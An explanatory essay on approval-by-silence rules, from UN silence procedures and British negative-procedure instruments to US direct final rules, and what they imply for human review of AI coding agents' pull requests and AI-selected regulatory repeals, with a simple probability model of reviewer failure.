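# Approval by silence in the human review of AI-generated changes

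## What approval by silence is and how it can fail

Approval by silence is a rule under which a proposal takes effect unless someone objects before a deadline. Diplomats use it to adopt texts without meeting, some government agencies use it to issue rules, and volunteers on open-source software projects use it for much of their routine business. The alternative is explicit approval, which requires a named person to say yes first. The choice between them matters more when an AI system writes the proposals, because it can produce them faster than people can read them. A reviewer who does not have to respond may well do nothing, and the record will then show "human review" when all that happened is that the deadline passed.

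Suppose a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes and runs changes to software on its own) rewrites the part of an online shop that checks discount codes. The new version passes the shop's automated tests, but it lets a customer use the same code twice. On Monday the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before it is merged into the project's code. The one engineer who understands discounts is on holiday. If the shop merges such changes after three days unless someone objects, the flaw reaches customers on Thursday. If the shop instead requires that engineer's approval, the change waits until she is back. No customer gets a double discount in the meantime, but a good change would be delayed just as long.

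Stalling of this kind is common. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub, and categorized a sample of 600 that failed to merge. In 228 of the 600 (38%), no person engaged meaningfully with the change before it closed. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers a separate sample of 353 rejected changes, of which 126 showed a visible technical failure and 117 showed no reason for the rejection. Reviewers may have read some of those 117, disliked them and closed them without comment. So silence is hard to interpret under explicit approval too, although there it holds a change back instead of letting it through.

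### Terms

The *objection window* is the time between notice of a proposal and when it takes effect, which is three days in the shop's case. Diplomats call approval by silence the *silence procedure*. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported that when the pandemic stopped meetings in March 2020, the UN General Assembly adopted a version in which its president circulated a draft, allowed at least 72 hours for objections and confirmed adoption if none came. Open-source projects have an equivalent called *lazy consensus*, in which a contributor states a plan, waits, and proceeds if nobody objects.

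Software projects also distinguish *review-then-commit*, where someone must review code before it enters the project, from *commit-then-review*, where trusted contributors add code first and others may have it removed. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term *management by consent* when a machine acts only after its operator approves and *management by exception* when it acts unless the operator intervenes. These are adjacent levels on the field's ten-level scale of automation.

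*Rubber-stamping* means letting a proposal through without examining it, whether by saying yes or by staying silent. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example. A recruitment tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although a person clicked "reject" each time, the ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions because nobody considered whether the score was right.

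One cause of rubber-stamping is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on its silence, instead of checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws the same conclusion as the British regulator, that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, no matter who formally made the decision.

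### What a silent reviewer may mean

When the shop's three days run out, the engineer may have read the change and agreed with it, read it and not cared either way, or never looked at it. She may also have spotted the double discount and preferred not to say so. The change merges in all four cases, and nothing in the project's history shows which one occurred.

Explicit votes show how reviewers regard a change, which silence does not. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that is home to many open-source projects, uses a scale on which +1 means yes and −1 means no. A +0 means the voter is content but has no strong feelings, while a −0 means "I won't get in the way, but I'd rather we didn't do this." Under review-then-commit, where changes need approval before they are committed, a +1 also strongly implies that the voter has personally tested the patch. Apache does not count a missing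 vote as a yes in a formal ballot. Under a silence deadline, someone who tested the change, someone who has no strong feelings, someone who mildly opposes it and someone who never read the email are all counted as agreeing if they don't reply.

Lawyers have long been wary of treating silence as agreement. The UN convention on international sales contracts provides that silence does not in itself amount to acceptance of an offer. Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial-law principles, lists exceptions, such as a long-standing business relationship or a trade custom that obliges a party to reject an offer it does not want. The EU's standard for personal data is stricter. In *Orange Romania*, the Court of Justice of the EU quoted the passage of the General Data Protection Regulation under which silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity should not count as consent.

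International law comes closest to a general test of when silence counts as acceptance. Azaria (2026), in *State silence in international law*, a talk to government legal advisers at the Council of Europe, argued that a state's silence has no legal meaning by default and can amount to acceptance only under certain conditions. The circumstances must have called for an objection. The state must have known of them, or ought to have known, and must have been able to react. A reasonable time must then have passed, which is shorter when the claim is clearer and more widely known.

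Most of this applies well to code review. A vague pull request title, a notification sent to a dormant account or a review window that spans a public holiday would each weaken the inference that silence meant agreement. But the idea that a party "ought to have known" does not carry over, because its use is in helping a court decide who should bear the consequences of a silence. A reviewer who ought to have read a change but didn't has caught no bugs, and the double discount still applies.

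Unwillingness to speak is the hardest of the four to see from outside. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) challenged the idea that silence at work is simply the opposite of speaking up, since silent employees often have opinions they are withholding. They may hold back from fear, from resignation or to spare a colleague. States also withhold their views. Azaria's anonymous questionnaire for government legal advisers lists eleven possible reasons for a state's silence, and respondents had experienced all eleven, though none of the replies came from Asia or the Pacific. When a machine proposes the change, the reviewer has no colleague to spare, which ought to make objecting easier. But EDPS notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because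 they feel unqualified to challenge it.

### A model of the two rules

A small model helps to separate these failures. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. One reviewer faces one flawed change, and four probabilities describe her:

- *a*, that she looks at the change at all
- *d*, that she finds the flaw if she looks
- *s*, that she speaks up if she finds it
- *r*, that she approves without looking, when the rule requires her approval

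In the model, a reviewer who finds the flaw never approves the change, so agreeing with a flawed change counts as failing to find the flaw. The model has no separate variable for indifference, but a reviewer who does not care will look less often and less closely, which lowers both *a* and *d*.

Under approval by silence the flawed change fails only if she looks, finds the flaw and speaks, so it passes with probability 1 − *a·d·s*. Under explicit approval it passes if she looks and misses the flaw, or if she does not look and approves anyway, which gives *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*. Subtracting one from the other leaves the gap between the rules:

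(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + *a·d*(1 − *s*)

If the reviewer reads 60% of flawed changes, finds the flaw in half of those, reports 80% of the flaws she finds, and approves half of the changes she hasn't read, then a flawed change passes under approval by silence with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 76%. Under explicit approval, the probability is 0.3 + 0.2, or 50%, where 0.3 is the share she reads without finding the flaw and 0.2 is the share she approves unread.

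Most of this gap of 26 percentage points has little to do with review. Twenty of the points come from changes that stalled because she neither looked at them nor approved them. Only six come from flaws that she found but would have kept quiet about, where explicit approval lets her stop the change by withholding her yes. Explicit approval also stalls sound changes. Even if she approves every sound change she reads, those she neither reads nor approves still stall, a share of (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), which is again 20%. Under approval by silence, in this model, no sound change stalls.

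The results depend heavily on *r*, the readiness to approve unread work:

| Reviewer (*a* = 0.6, *d* = 0.5 throughout) | Flawed changes passed by silence | Flawed changes passed by explicit approval | Gap, in points | Sound changes stalled by explicit approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never approves unread work (*r* = 0, *s* = 0.8) | 76% | 30% | 46 | 40% |
| First example (*r* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8) | 76% | 50% | 26 | 20% |
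| Approves most unread work (*r* = 0.9, *s* = 0.8) | 76% | 66% | 10 | 4% |
| Approves all unread work (*r* = 1, *s* = 0.8) | 76% | 70% | 6 | 0% |
| Approves all unread work, always speaks up (*r* = 1, *s* = 1) | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the two rules produce the same result. Requiring explicit approval doesn't help a team whose approvers click yes on everything they haven't read and whose members are willing to object. The choice of rule matters only to the extent that approvers withhold explicit approval from changes they haven't read.

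One of the model's assumptions favors explicit approval, and another may. The first is that a reviewer who finds a flaw never approves the change. She might approve it anyway, for the same reasons EDPS gives for operators not overriding a system. If reviewers who are reluctant to object approve as readily as they stay silent, explicit approval passes 56% of flawed changes in the first example, and its remaining 20-point advantage comes entirely from stalling. The second assumption is that *a* is the same under both rules. Putting one person's name on a decision might make her look more often, but a long queue of compulsory approvals might raise *r*. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

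The 20% stall is not unreasonable next to the GitHub figures. About 28.5% of the pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues studied had not merged. If the 38% share of neglected changes held for all the unmerged ones, roughly one AI-written change in nine would have gone unmerged through neglect. This estimate is crude because the sample gave extra weight to the less prolific agents, and some of the neglected changes surely should not have been merged anyway.

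The model also shows why the *objection rate*, the share of proposals to which reviewers object, is by itself poor evidence of how well they catch flaws. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain a flaw and the reviewer in the first example works under approval by silence. She objects to 24% of the flawed changes, which is 1.2% of all changes. A perfect reviewer would object equally often to the work of a better agent, one with flaws in only 1.2% of its changes. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to hide known errors, called *seeded flaws*, among the real proposals and count how many the reviewer finds.

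### How strong is the pull of doing nothing?

The best-known measurements come from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health-care and insurance company that changed its workplace savings plan in April 1998. Before then, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. Afterwards the company enrolled new hires automatically, at 3% of pay in a money market fund, unless they declined. Among employees with between 3 and 15 months at the company, 86% of those hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired in the year before it. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same date, but a separate comparison of cohorts suggested this made almost no difference.

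The default also affected how much people saved. About 76% of the automatically enrolled participants were still at the 3% rate, which only about one in ten of the earlier joiners had picked. Part of the difference came from people who would not otherwise have joined. Madrian and Shea calculated that these people, together with the few who would have picked 3% anyway, would put about 53% of all new hires at that rate. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one new hire in eight would probably have joined anyway at another rate but stayed at the default. Many employees seem to have taken the default as advice from the company.

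Later work cut the long-run effect down considerably. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees at nine firms and allowed for job changes, withdrawals and the tendency of unenrolled workers to catch up by themselves. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Many people also got round to refusing a default they disliked: across 21 plans that raised contributions automatically, only 43% of employees took the increase on the first scheduled date. (Records from the plan administrator Vanguard put acceptance higher, at 63% after a year.)

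Catching up takes months or years, and a three-day objection window is too short for that, so the 1998 figures may be the better guide to review in this respect. In other respects, pension saving is a poor model. A saver decides what she wants for herself, and saving 3% in a money market fund is tolerable for most people even if they never think about it. A reviewer has to find out whether something is wrong, usually on behalf of users, and may have to do so dozens of times a week. The pension studies also measure how many people act, not how many errors they catch, so the jump from 37% to 86% doesn't give us a value for *a* or *d*.

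Reviewers may still read a default as advice, but with less justification than the employees had. The employer had at least chosen the 3% rate for its staff. A merge date on an AI-written pull request can look like a similar endorsement even though no person has yet judged the code fit to merge.

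## Silence procedures in diplomacy

Diplomats work under the same kind of default as the pension savers, but reading proposals and objecting to them is their job. They should therefore be among the people most able to keep reviewing proposals when silence counts as approval. The UN General Assembly provided an unusually good test in 2020, when it made most of its decisions this way for five months and published the results.

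### The General Assembly's 72 hours

The UN General Assembly's 193 members normally adopt resolutions by consensus or majority vote. After the pandemic stopped their meetings, they adopted decision 74/544, *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly during the coronavirus disease* (2020), on 27 March 2020. It authorized the Assembly's president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, to circulate drafts to all members under a silence period of at least 72 hours.

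Under the Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the president consults the General Committee, which steers the Assembly's business, once the sponsors have a final text. He then sends every member the draft, any available information on its cost to the UN, and the exact time the silence ends. If even one state emails him a letter of disagreement before the deadline, the draft is not adopted. After a text passes, states other than its sponsors can file an "explanation of position" recording what they disliked about it.

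If a state broke the silence, the president told all members and could send the draft back to its sponsors or a facilitator for more talks. A revised draft then got a new silence period. Nobody could call a vote, because the Assembly had no means of holding one remotely.

The lack of a vote made objections much more powerful. Normally, a state that opposes a resolution can force a vote but may be outvoted. Under decision 74/544, one state could block a text that the other 192 members supported, so a mission that disliked part of a text had good reason to send a letter of objection.

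### How often states objected

The Assembly's *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions* (2020) lists 37 resolutions and 34 decisions that passed by silence between March and August. Letters from the president and press reports show at least five broken silences in the same period, or roughly one round in fifteen.

Most of the 71 texts that passed were not very contentious. The Assembly adopted 21 of the resolutions on a single day, 30 June. Nearly all of these concerned peacekeeping funding, and the Assembly's budget committee had already recommended them. Many of the decisions postponed meetings or filled committee seats, and three extended the silence procedure itself. In these cases the silence period mostly confirmed an earlier review.

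States objected to texts on which they were still divided. Russia's first pandemic draft urged an end to economic sanctions, and Ukraine, Georgia, the United States and the European Union blocked it, according to an AFP report in Rappler. The president had granted more time but withdrew the extension the same day. Muhammad-Bande (2020), in *Draft resolution entitled “Declaration of solidarity of the United Nations”*, explained that several delegations had made clear that more time would not settle their differences. A revised Russian draft failed on 22 April.

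Syria and Iran blocked a Saudi draft on the same day, according to Middle East Online's *Syria, Iran block Saudi resolution on pandemic at UN General Assembly*. When Saudi Arabia later introduced its text at a meeting, Syria's representative complained that there had been no negotiation or transparent discussion of its substance, the United Nations reported. So states may break a silence because they dislike the text or because they were left out of drafting it.

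In June a proposal to let the Assembly vote remotely went out under the silence procedure, which let any single member block a text. The Assembly's *Letter to Member States for 19 June on COVID19 Silence Procedure* (2020) announced that this proposal, too, had drawn an objection. The members therefore kept the silence procedure instead of adopting remote voting.

On 20 April the Assembly adopted a Mexican-led resolution on fair access to any future COVID-19 vaccine. Diplomats told AFP that the United States opposed it, partly because it highlighted the "crucial leading role" of the World Health Organization (WHO), but tried to object just after the deadline. The president's office announced the adoption three hours late. The US mission did not comment, so this account rests on unnamed diplomats. If they were right, the United States had the resources to review the draft, read it and decided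 to object, but the Assembly still counted it as agreeing.

### The anniversary declaration

Ambassadors from Qatar and Sweden led consultations on a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, which went through several rounds and was due to pass on 24 June. Britain's acting ambassador then objected on behalf of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India, according to *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution* by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN.

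The six states objected to one phrase near the end, "to realise our shared vision for a common future." Several sources told UNA-UK that it sounded too much like the Chinese Communist Party's description of its foreign policy. UNA-UK pointed out that the phrase had appeared in UN documents for decades, including the British-supported resolution that launched work on the declaration.

Udayavani's *Phrase in UN 75th anniversary draft declaration changed after objection by India* reported that Muhammad-Bande offered "the common future of present and coming generations" instead on 25 June, and that nobody had objected by the following evening. By then there was also a problem with a sentence on greenhouse gases, which had concerned "one Member State". Muhammad-Bande (2020) proposed new wording for it in a letter of 3 July, *PGA letter on UN75 silence procedure*. He opened another silence period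 that Friday, to end at 3 p.m. on Monday, and appealed to all delegations to agree on a text that "already enjoys consensus on all its other elements". Nobody objected. UNA-UK presumed that the state was the United States, which was about to leave the Paris climate agreement.

These readers were clearly paying attention. They noticed a few words near the end of a long text and recognized whose language they resembled. But they had found a political liability to themselves rather than a mistake. The episode is good evidence that states read closely for anything that affects their interests, and much weaker evidence that they would notice a wrong figure in an annex that affected no state in particular.

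### More steps before the deadline

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, requires more safeguards before a silence period can begin. The *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) require the chair to ensure that all the states have discussed a draft before submitting it for adoption. In the OSCE's regular councils, the chair can suggest a silence period only during a meeting, and any representative there can refuse it. For decisions that foreign ministers take between their meetings, the states must first have reached or approached consensus, and the silence period then lasts at least five days. A written objection or a proposed amendment breaks the silence.

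Ministers appointed the OSCE's Secretary General by silence procedure in July 2017. The OSCE's journal records interpretative statements on the appointment from seven states, including Russia and the United States. Such statements let a state put its view on the record without blocking the text. Explanations of position at the UN and −0 votes at Apache serve a similar purpose.

States often let a text pass while recording reservations about it. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) points out that a state that joins a consensus does not necessarily agree with the whole text. In July 2025, for example, the United States let a UN working group on digital security adopt its final report but dissociated itself from four passages over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. This practice makes silence easier to interpret. It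 is less useful for handling defects, since a flawed passage takes effect whether or not someone has recorded a reservation about it.

NATO holds no votes either. Its members consult so regularly that they often know each other's positions before a decision comes up, so a deadline for objections is unlikely to surprise anyone.

### Treaty amendments that bind unless states object

Under a procedure called *tacit acceptance*, silence can also bind states to new treaty obligations. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began using it after explicit approval had failed. The IMO's *Conventions* explains that amendments to early shipping treaties usually needed formal acceptance from two thirds of the parties. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough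 acceptances to take effect. Since governments had already agreed to the texts at the IMO, their failure to formally accept them looks more like stalling than opposition.

The 1974 version of SOLAS reversed the default. An amendment to most of its technical annexes now counts as accepted after two years unless enough governments object. The IMO's safety committee can change that period, but not to less than one year. The amendment fails if objections come from either

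- more than one third of the contracting governments, or
- contracting governments that own at least half of the world's gross merchant tonnage.

IMO amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

The thresholds make a single objection much weaker than it was in the General Assembly. In a treaty with 150 parties, 51 governments would have to object to block an amendment, or fewer if they accounted for half the world's shipping. A ministry that finds a problem late has to persuade dozens of other governments, so most of the useful review probably happens in committee before the IMO adopts the text.

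Under the International Health Regulations, which have 196 states parties, an objection instead exempts the objector and leaves everyone else bound. WHO members adopted a set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and the WHO formally notified states of them in September. Britain then had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or enter reservations, and health officials used the time to lead a review across government, according to an answer published by the UK Parliament.

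The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, according to a Reuters report in New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The amendments took effect in September without the United States. The long window let a new US administration reconsider a text that its predecessor had allowed through. A three-day window would not have been long enough for that or for Britain's review.

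### Where diplomatic review is weak

Diplomats keep reading drafts because it is their job and because the texts affect their own governments. They have often also helped negotiate the draft, and at the UN and the OSCE their objection stops it. Self-interest also matters in the legal test of acquiescence, because on Azaria's reading of the case law, a state's silence can count as acceptance only if the claim affects that state's own rights.

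The UN's emergency procedure may have damaged negotiation more than any other condition. Social Watch's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020) records that, during parallel talks in the UN's Economic and Social Council, the Philippines said silence was appropriate only for procedural questions or matters "on which there is clear consensus". The Philippines argued that everything else should wait until delegations could meet and negotiate. The cases in which states broke silence in 2020 fit that view fairly well.

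Limited staff can also keep states silent. Azaria warns that urging governments to speak up about everything ignores the limited resources of most states. Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki (2022) observe in *Silence in WTO* that the World Trade Organization's growing agenda places increasing demands on members, which may not respond to everything. The General Assembly's deadlines also came in clusters. Nine silence periods ended on Easter Monday, 13 April 2020, according to the Assembly's *Decisions/Resolutions Currently Under Silence Procedure*, and 21 budget texts passed on 30 June. A large mission can give each draft to a specialist, but a small one probably has to choose which drafts to read and trust others to object to the rest if necessary.

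That trust is often reasonable, because so many others are looking. If each of the 193 missions independently had a 2% chance of spotting a particular problem and objecting, at least one would object 98% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁹³). The real figure would be lower, since missions share information and blind spots, and lower still if each left the reading to the others.

A state that objects alone also risks public criticism. Britain had five allies, but UNA-UK still publicly criticized it for standing against 187 of the UN's 193 members over what might look like a trivial phrase. After Russia's second draft failed, its UN mission blamed "a group of Western states and their supporters" in *On the work of the United Nations General Assembly*. The president's letters announcing the April breaks did not name the objectors, but journalists soon did. A small state that depends on its neighbors' goodwill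 has more to lose from this kind of attention than Britain or the United States. It is not known how many such states disliked a text and kept quiet.

### What a reviewer of machine proposals lacks

The engineer at the online shop has some of the diplomat's advantages. She is a professional who understands the subject, and her objection stops the merge. Objecting should also be easier for her than for a diplomat, since a coding agent won't take offense or criticize her publicly, although the colleague who assigned the task may still want it finished.

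The reviewer has usually had no part in earlier negotiation. A coding agent can write a whole change before any reviewer sees it, so all of the review has to happen in the three-day window, including the part that the UN's budget committee did before its texts reached the silence stage. The reviewer also has less at stake than a diplomat. A double discount costs the shop money, but it may not affect her unless she is also the person who gets called when the checkout fails.

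She also reviews alone. The reviewer in the model's first example stops 24% of flawed changes, while five such reviewers, working independently and each with a veto, would stop about 75%. Adding names to a notification list will not achieve this if everyone on it assumes that someone else is reading the changes.

The engineer also faces a much faster pace than the diplomats did. The General Assembly passed about three texts a week by silence, with 193 missions to read them, while a few coding agents could open that many pull requests in an hour. Objecting may not reduce her work, either. Russia's revised draft entered a second silence period 15 days after the first one failed, but a coding agent can return a revised change within minutes. If each revision starts a new countdown, she has to keep reading and objecting, because the change is approved as soon as one version gets no objection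 in time.

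## Government rules that take effect unless someone objects

Governments also use approval by silence at home, and for many more texts than the General Assembly did. In the 1999–2000 parliamentary session, British ministers put 1,241 instruments before Parliament under a rule of this kind, or about 24 a week. That is closer than the General Assembly's volume to the load of an engineer who reviews coding agents' work. Most of the people who could object also had no part in writing the text, so their position is closer to the engineer's than to a diplomat's.

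### Britain's negative procedure

Acts of Parliament leave much of the detail to ministers, who fill it in through statutory instruments. Most of these go through the *negative procedure*. Parliament does not have to approve the instrument, but either House can annul it by passing a motion within a set period, usually 40 days (UK Parliament, *Negative procedure*). Ministers have used the procedure for some important subjects, including welfare, planning and pandemic travel restrictions, according to *Living on a prayer motion* by the Hansard Society, a research group.

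Annulment is extremely rare. MPs have annulled six instruments since the Statutory Instruments Act of 1946: four in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979, according to the Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. In the House of Lords, officials knew of only one outright rejection, of election rules for London in February 2000, according to an answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. The Institute for Government, a think tank, knows of none since and describes the veto as theoretical.

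MPs rarely even vote on negative instruments. Across the three sessions from 1997 to 2000, ministers laid 4,098 of them before the Commons, and MPs voted on 18 (0.4%), according to official figures in Hansard. In 1994–95, according to an answer in Hansard (1996), a committee of both Houses considered 1,210 such instruments, and members debated ten motions against them.

But these figures are weak evidence of how many members wanted to object. An MP who finds a flaw can table a motion to annul, but a debate is likely only if the official Opposition tables it. A motion from an ordinary backbencher will probably not be debated. The Hansard Society also describes three debates that the government scheduled after the 40 days had run out, when MPs could no longer annul the instruments. The 1946 act obliges the government to revoke an instrument only if a House votes against it within that period.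 In the model's terms, *s* is low here even among people who are willing to speak up.

An instrument can also already be law during the 40 days. In that respect, the procedure is more like commit-then-review than the online shop's three-day wait.

More important instruments go through the affirmative procedure, which requires Parliament to vote for them. Rejection is also rare under this procedure. The 2002 answer lists two affirmative instruments that the Lords had refused to approve, one in 1968 and one in 2000. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, counted only 17 rejections by either House among some 170,000 instruments of all kinds since 1950, according to Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*. A government with a majority can usually win the vote, so requiring one rarely changes the outcome. The procedure does guarantee a debate in each House, as UK Parliament's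 *The Legislative Process* notes, so a minister has to explain the instrument.

### Canada's unread estimates

In the House of Commons of Canada, silence can replace a committee's review of government spending. Each year the House sends the government's spending plans, called the main estimates, to its committees. Under Standing Order 81(4), as worded in a proposed revision by the House, each committee "shall consider and shall report, or shall be deemed to have reported" them by a deadline. If a committee does nothing, the House proceeds as though it had reported. The House must still vote to approve the money.

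There seems to be no official count of how many estimates go unexamined, and it would be hard to get one from the formal record. On 26 May 2026, the House sat as a committee on the Department of Finance's estimates. At 10:57 p.m. the chair announced that "all votes are deemed reported" (a "vote" here is an item of spending), according to openparliament.ca's *Department of Finance—Main Estimates, 2026-27* (2026). The same words would apply to estimates that a committee had never examined. To count those, someone would have to check each committee's minutes to see whether it held a meeting on them.

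In Ontario, a committee selects some ministries' estimates for study, and the rest "shall be deemed to be passed by the Committee", according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Standing Committee on Estimates*. This version is more transparent because anyone can see which estimates the committee did not choose to study.

### American direct final rules

US federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the significant ones before publishing the final rule. For a *direct final rule*, the agency publishes the final text immediately, and it becomes law on a stated date unless an adverse comment arrives first. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, set out this technique for noncontroversial rules in *Procedures for Noncontroversial and Expedited Rulemaking* (1995). According to Squillace's *Best Practices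 for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking* (2024), the comment period is usually 30 days, and an agency that receives adverse comments generally has to withdraw the rule and start the ordinary process.

Objections are much more common in the United States than in Britain. In most years, agencies withdrew between 5% and 10% of their direct final rules, according to Brookings' *Contestation of direct final rules during the Trump administration*. In 2017 they withdrew 63 out of 169, or 37%. Objectors don't need a party's support or debating time, because anyone can comment anonymously on a government website.

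However, the agency that wrote the rule decides whether an objection counts. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, covers the 12 direct final rules with the largest economic effects that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. The agencies reviewed comments on each rule but withdrew none of the rules, because they concluded that no comment warranted it. A UN president in 2020 could not make that judgment, because one letter of disagreement stopped the text.

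The Department of Energy has used this discretion in several ways. In May 2025 it issued a batch of direct final and proposed rules to eliminate 47 regulations (Ashworth, *DOE Withdraws, Delays Certain Deregulation Rulemaking Efforts*, 2025). Two commenters raised substantive objections to one rule, which repealed provisions on collecting energy data. The department answered them, moved the effective date to 13 August and kept the rule (Department of Energy, *Collection of Information Under the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act*, 2025). In September it withdrew another rule, on sex discrimination in sports programs. It postponed a third, on nondiscrimination in construction, until September, then December, then March 2026 (Department of Energy, 2025). Counting only withdrawals would show an objection to just one of these three rules.

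A rule that the department issued on 29 May 2026 relied on silence in two ways. It was to take effect on 13 July unless adverse comments arrived, and it would then have made 21 parts of the department's regulations expire after a year unless officials acted to keep them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). One commenter pointed out that the regulations would lapse even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. The department can still adopt the plan through the ordinary process, because it published an identical proposed rule the same day it issued the withdrawn one.

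### What a low objection rate can mean

Britain's 0.4% voting rate could be low because departments consulted the affected people in advance, drafted carefully and used the procedure mainly for routine matters. It could also be low because hardly anyone read the instruments, or because readers found problems but could not get a vote. The rate would be 0.4% if 0.4% of instruments were flawed and MPs voted on all of those, but also if 10% were flawed and MPs voted on one in 25 of them.

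The American figures for 2017 show that a high objection rate is also hard to interpret. Brookings graded the comments on rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew and later finalized. Of 189 comments on the 2017 rules, 96 had little bearing on the rule, including insults aimed at the president and one that read only "bad idea." Just 35 came from people with a solid knowledge of the contents. In 2005, 11 of 22 comments were knowledgeable and 8 were irrelevant. The withdrawal rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. A 21-comment dispute over Rhode Island's vehicle inspections included so much incoherent text that Brookings wondered whether people had programmed bots to write it.

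The EPA later finalized 68 of the 79 withdrawn rules that Brookings examined from 2005, 2009 and 2017. It explicitly accepted 16 of the 35 knowledgeable comments from 2017. Of those 16, some simply expressed support, but many others asked for a clarification, a correction or a different date. These accepted changes are decent evidence that somebody had read the text and improved it, which a count of withdrawals cannot show.

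Later corrections reveal some of the flaws that objectors missed. When the Energy Department answered the comments on its energy-data rule, it also corrected the original notice, which had named the wrong office. The error was minor, but the department's own review had missed it before publication. Corrections undercount these flaws because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

A body that reads everything would give a better estimate. Britain's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments comes close, because it checks whether instruments are lawful and properly drafted without waiting for a member to complain. If it regularly found defects in instruments that no member had opposed, the members' silence would look more like neglect. Its findings still would not show whether the policies were good ones.

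Seeded flaws would settle the question for code, but they are hard to use in public rulemaking because an agency can't reasonably publish a defective rule to test whether anyone objects. It could instead add wrong recommendations to an internal list of AI-selected repeals, where much of their review takes place.

### An AI-selected list of repeals

In July 2025 the Washington Post described an AI tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team Elon Musk had led to cut federal spending. According to DOGE's slides, the tool would analyze about 200,000 federal regulations and identify roughly half of them for elimination. DOGE estimated in the slides that 100,000 repeals would take 3.6 million hours of human work under the existing process, or 36 hours each, and said it would save 93% of that time. That would leave about two and a half hours for each repeal.

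The best-documented trial took place at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks, according to the slides. Staff in the public housing office received a spreadsheet of about a thousand rows, with passages the tool had flagged as overreach by HUD and suggested new wording, according to a Wired report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE Put a College Student in Charge of Using AI*.

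The instructions to staff, which HUD (2026) later released, described the spreadsheet as a "thorough analysis" and the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Staff who disagreed were to say so and give their reasons in the columns provided. According to the Post, staff could also mark that they agreed or that a deletion should go further. It is not clear how HUD treated rows left blank, but objecting took more work than accepting, so a tired reviewer with a vague doubt would have had good reason not to object.

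The instructions may also have worked as advice, much as the employer's 3% savings rate did. Staff learned that a system had already done a thorough analysis, which is a reason not to repeat it. But the tool's developers had also set it to look for rules that imposed costs on private companies or limited business innovation, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). Reviewers might therefore have mistaken a policy preference for a finding about the law.

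One HUD employee who took part told the Post that the tool made several errors. In a couple of places, it had marked a regulation as exceeding the statute when, on the employee's reading, the tool had misread the language and the regulation was correct. At least one reviewer therefore compared the output with the law, but the employee's account does not include an error rate. Nobody has published how many of the 1,083 decisions staff disputed, or how many people shared the work. At an hour per section, one person would have needed 27 working weeks, but a team of 14 could have finished in two.

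Under the plan described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, attorneys would review the suggestions and agency staff would make the final decision, so silence alone was not supposed to be enough. HUD told the Post in 2025 that it had not made any final decisions about using AI to cut rules. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that the documents do not establish whether HUD changed any rule because of the tool. The danger is that attorneys may assume program staff checked every row, even if some rows got through because nobody had time to write an objection.

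### AI-drafted rules at the Department of Transportation

The Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to use AI to write rules as well as select them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had shown more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. A presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member recalled that the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part with legal force.

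An experienced rule writer would notice an omission like that immediately. A plausible sentence that misstates an existing statute would be harder to catch, and the presenter expected staff to catch such errors. One attendee recalled that Gemini would do 80% to 90% of the writing and employees the rest. Another described the future job as proofreading "this machine product". The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, according to meeting notes.

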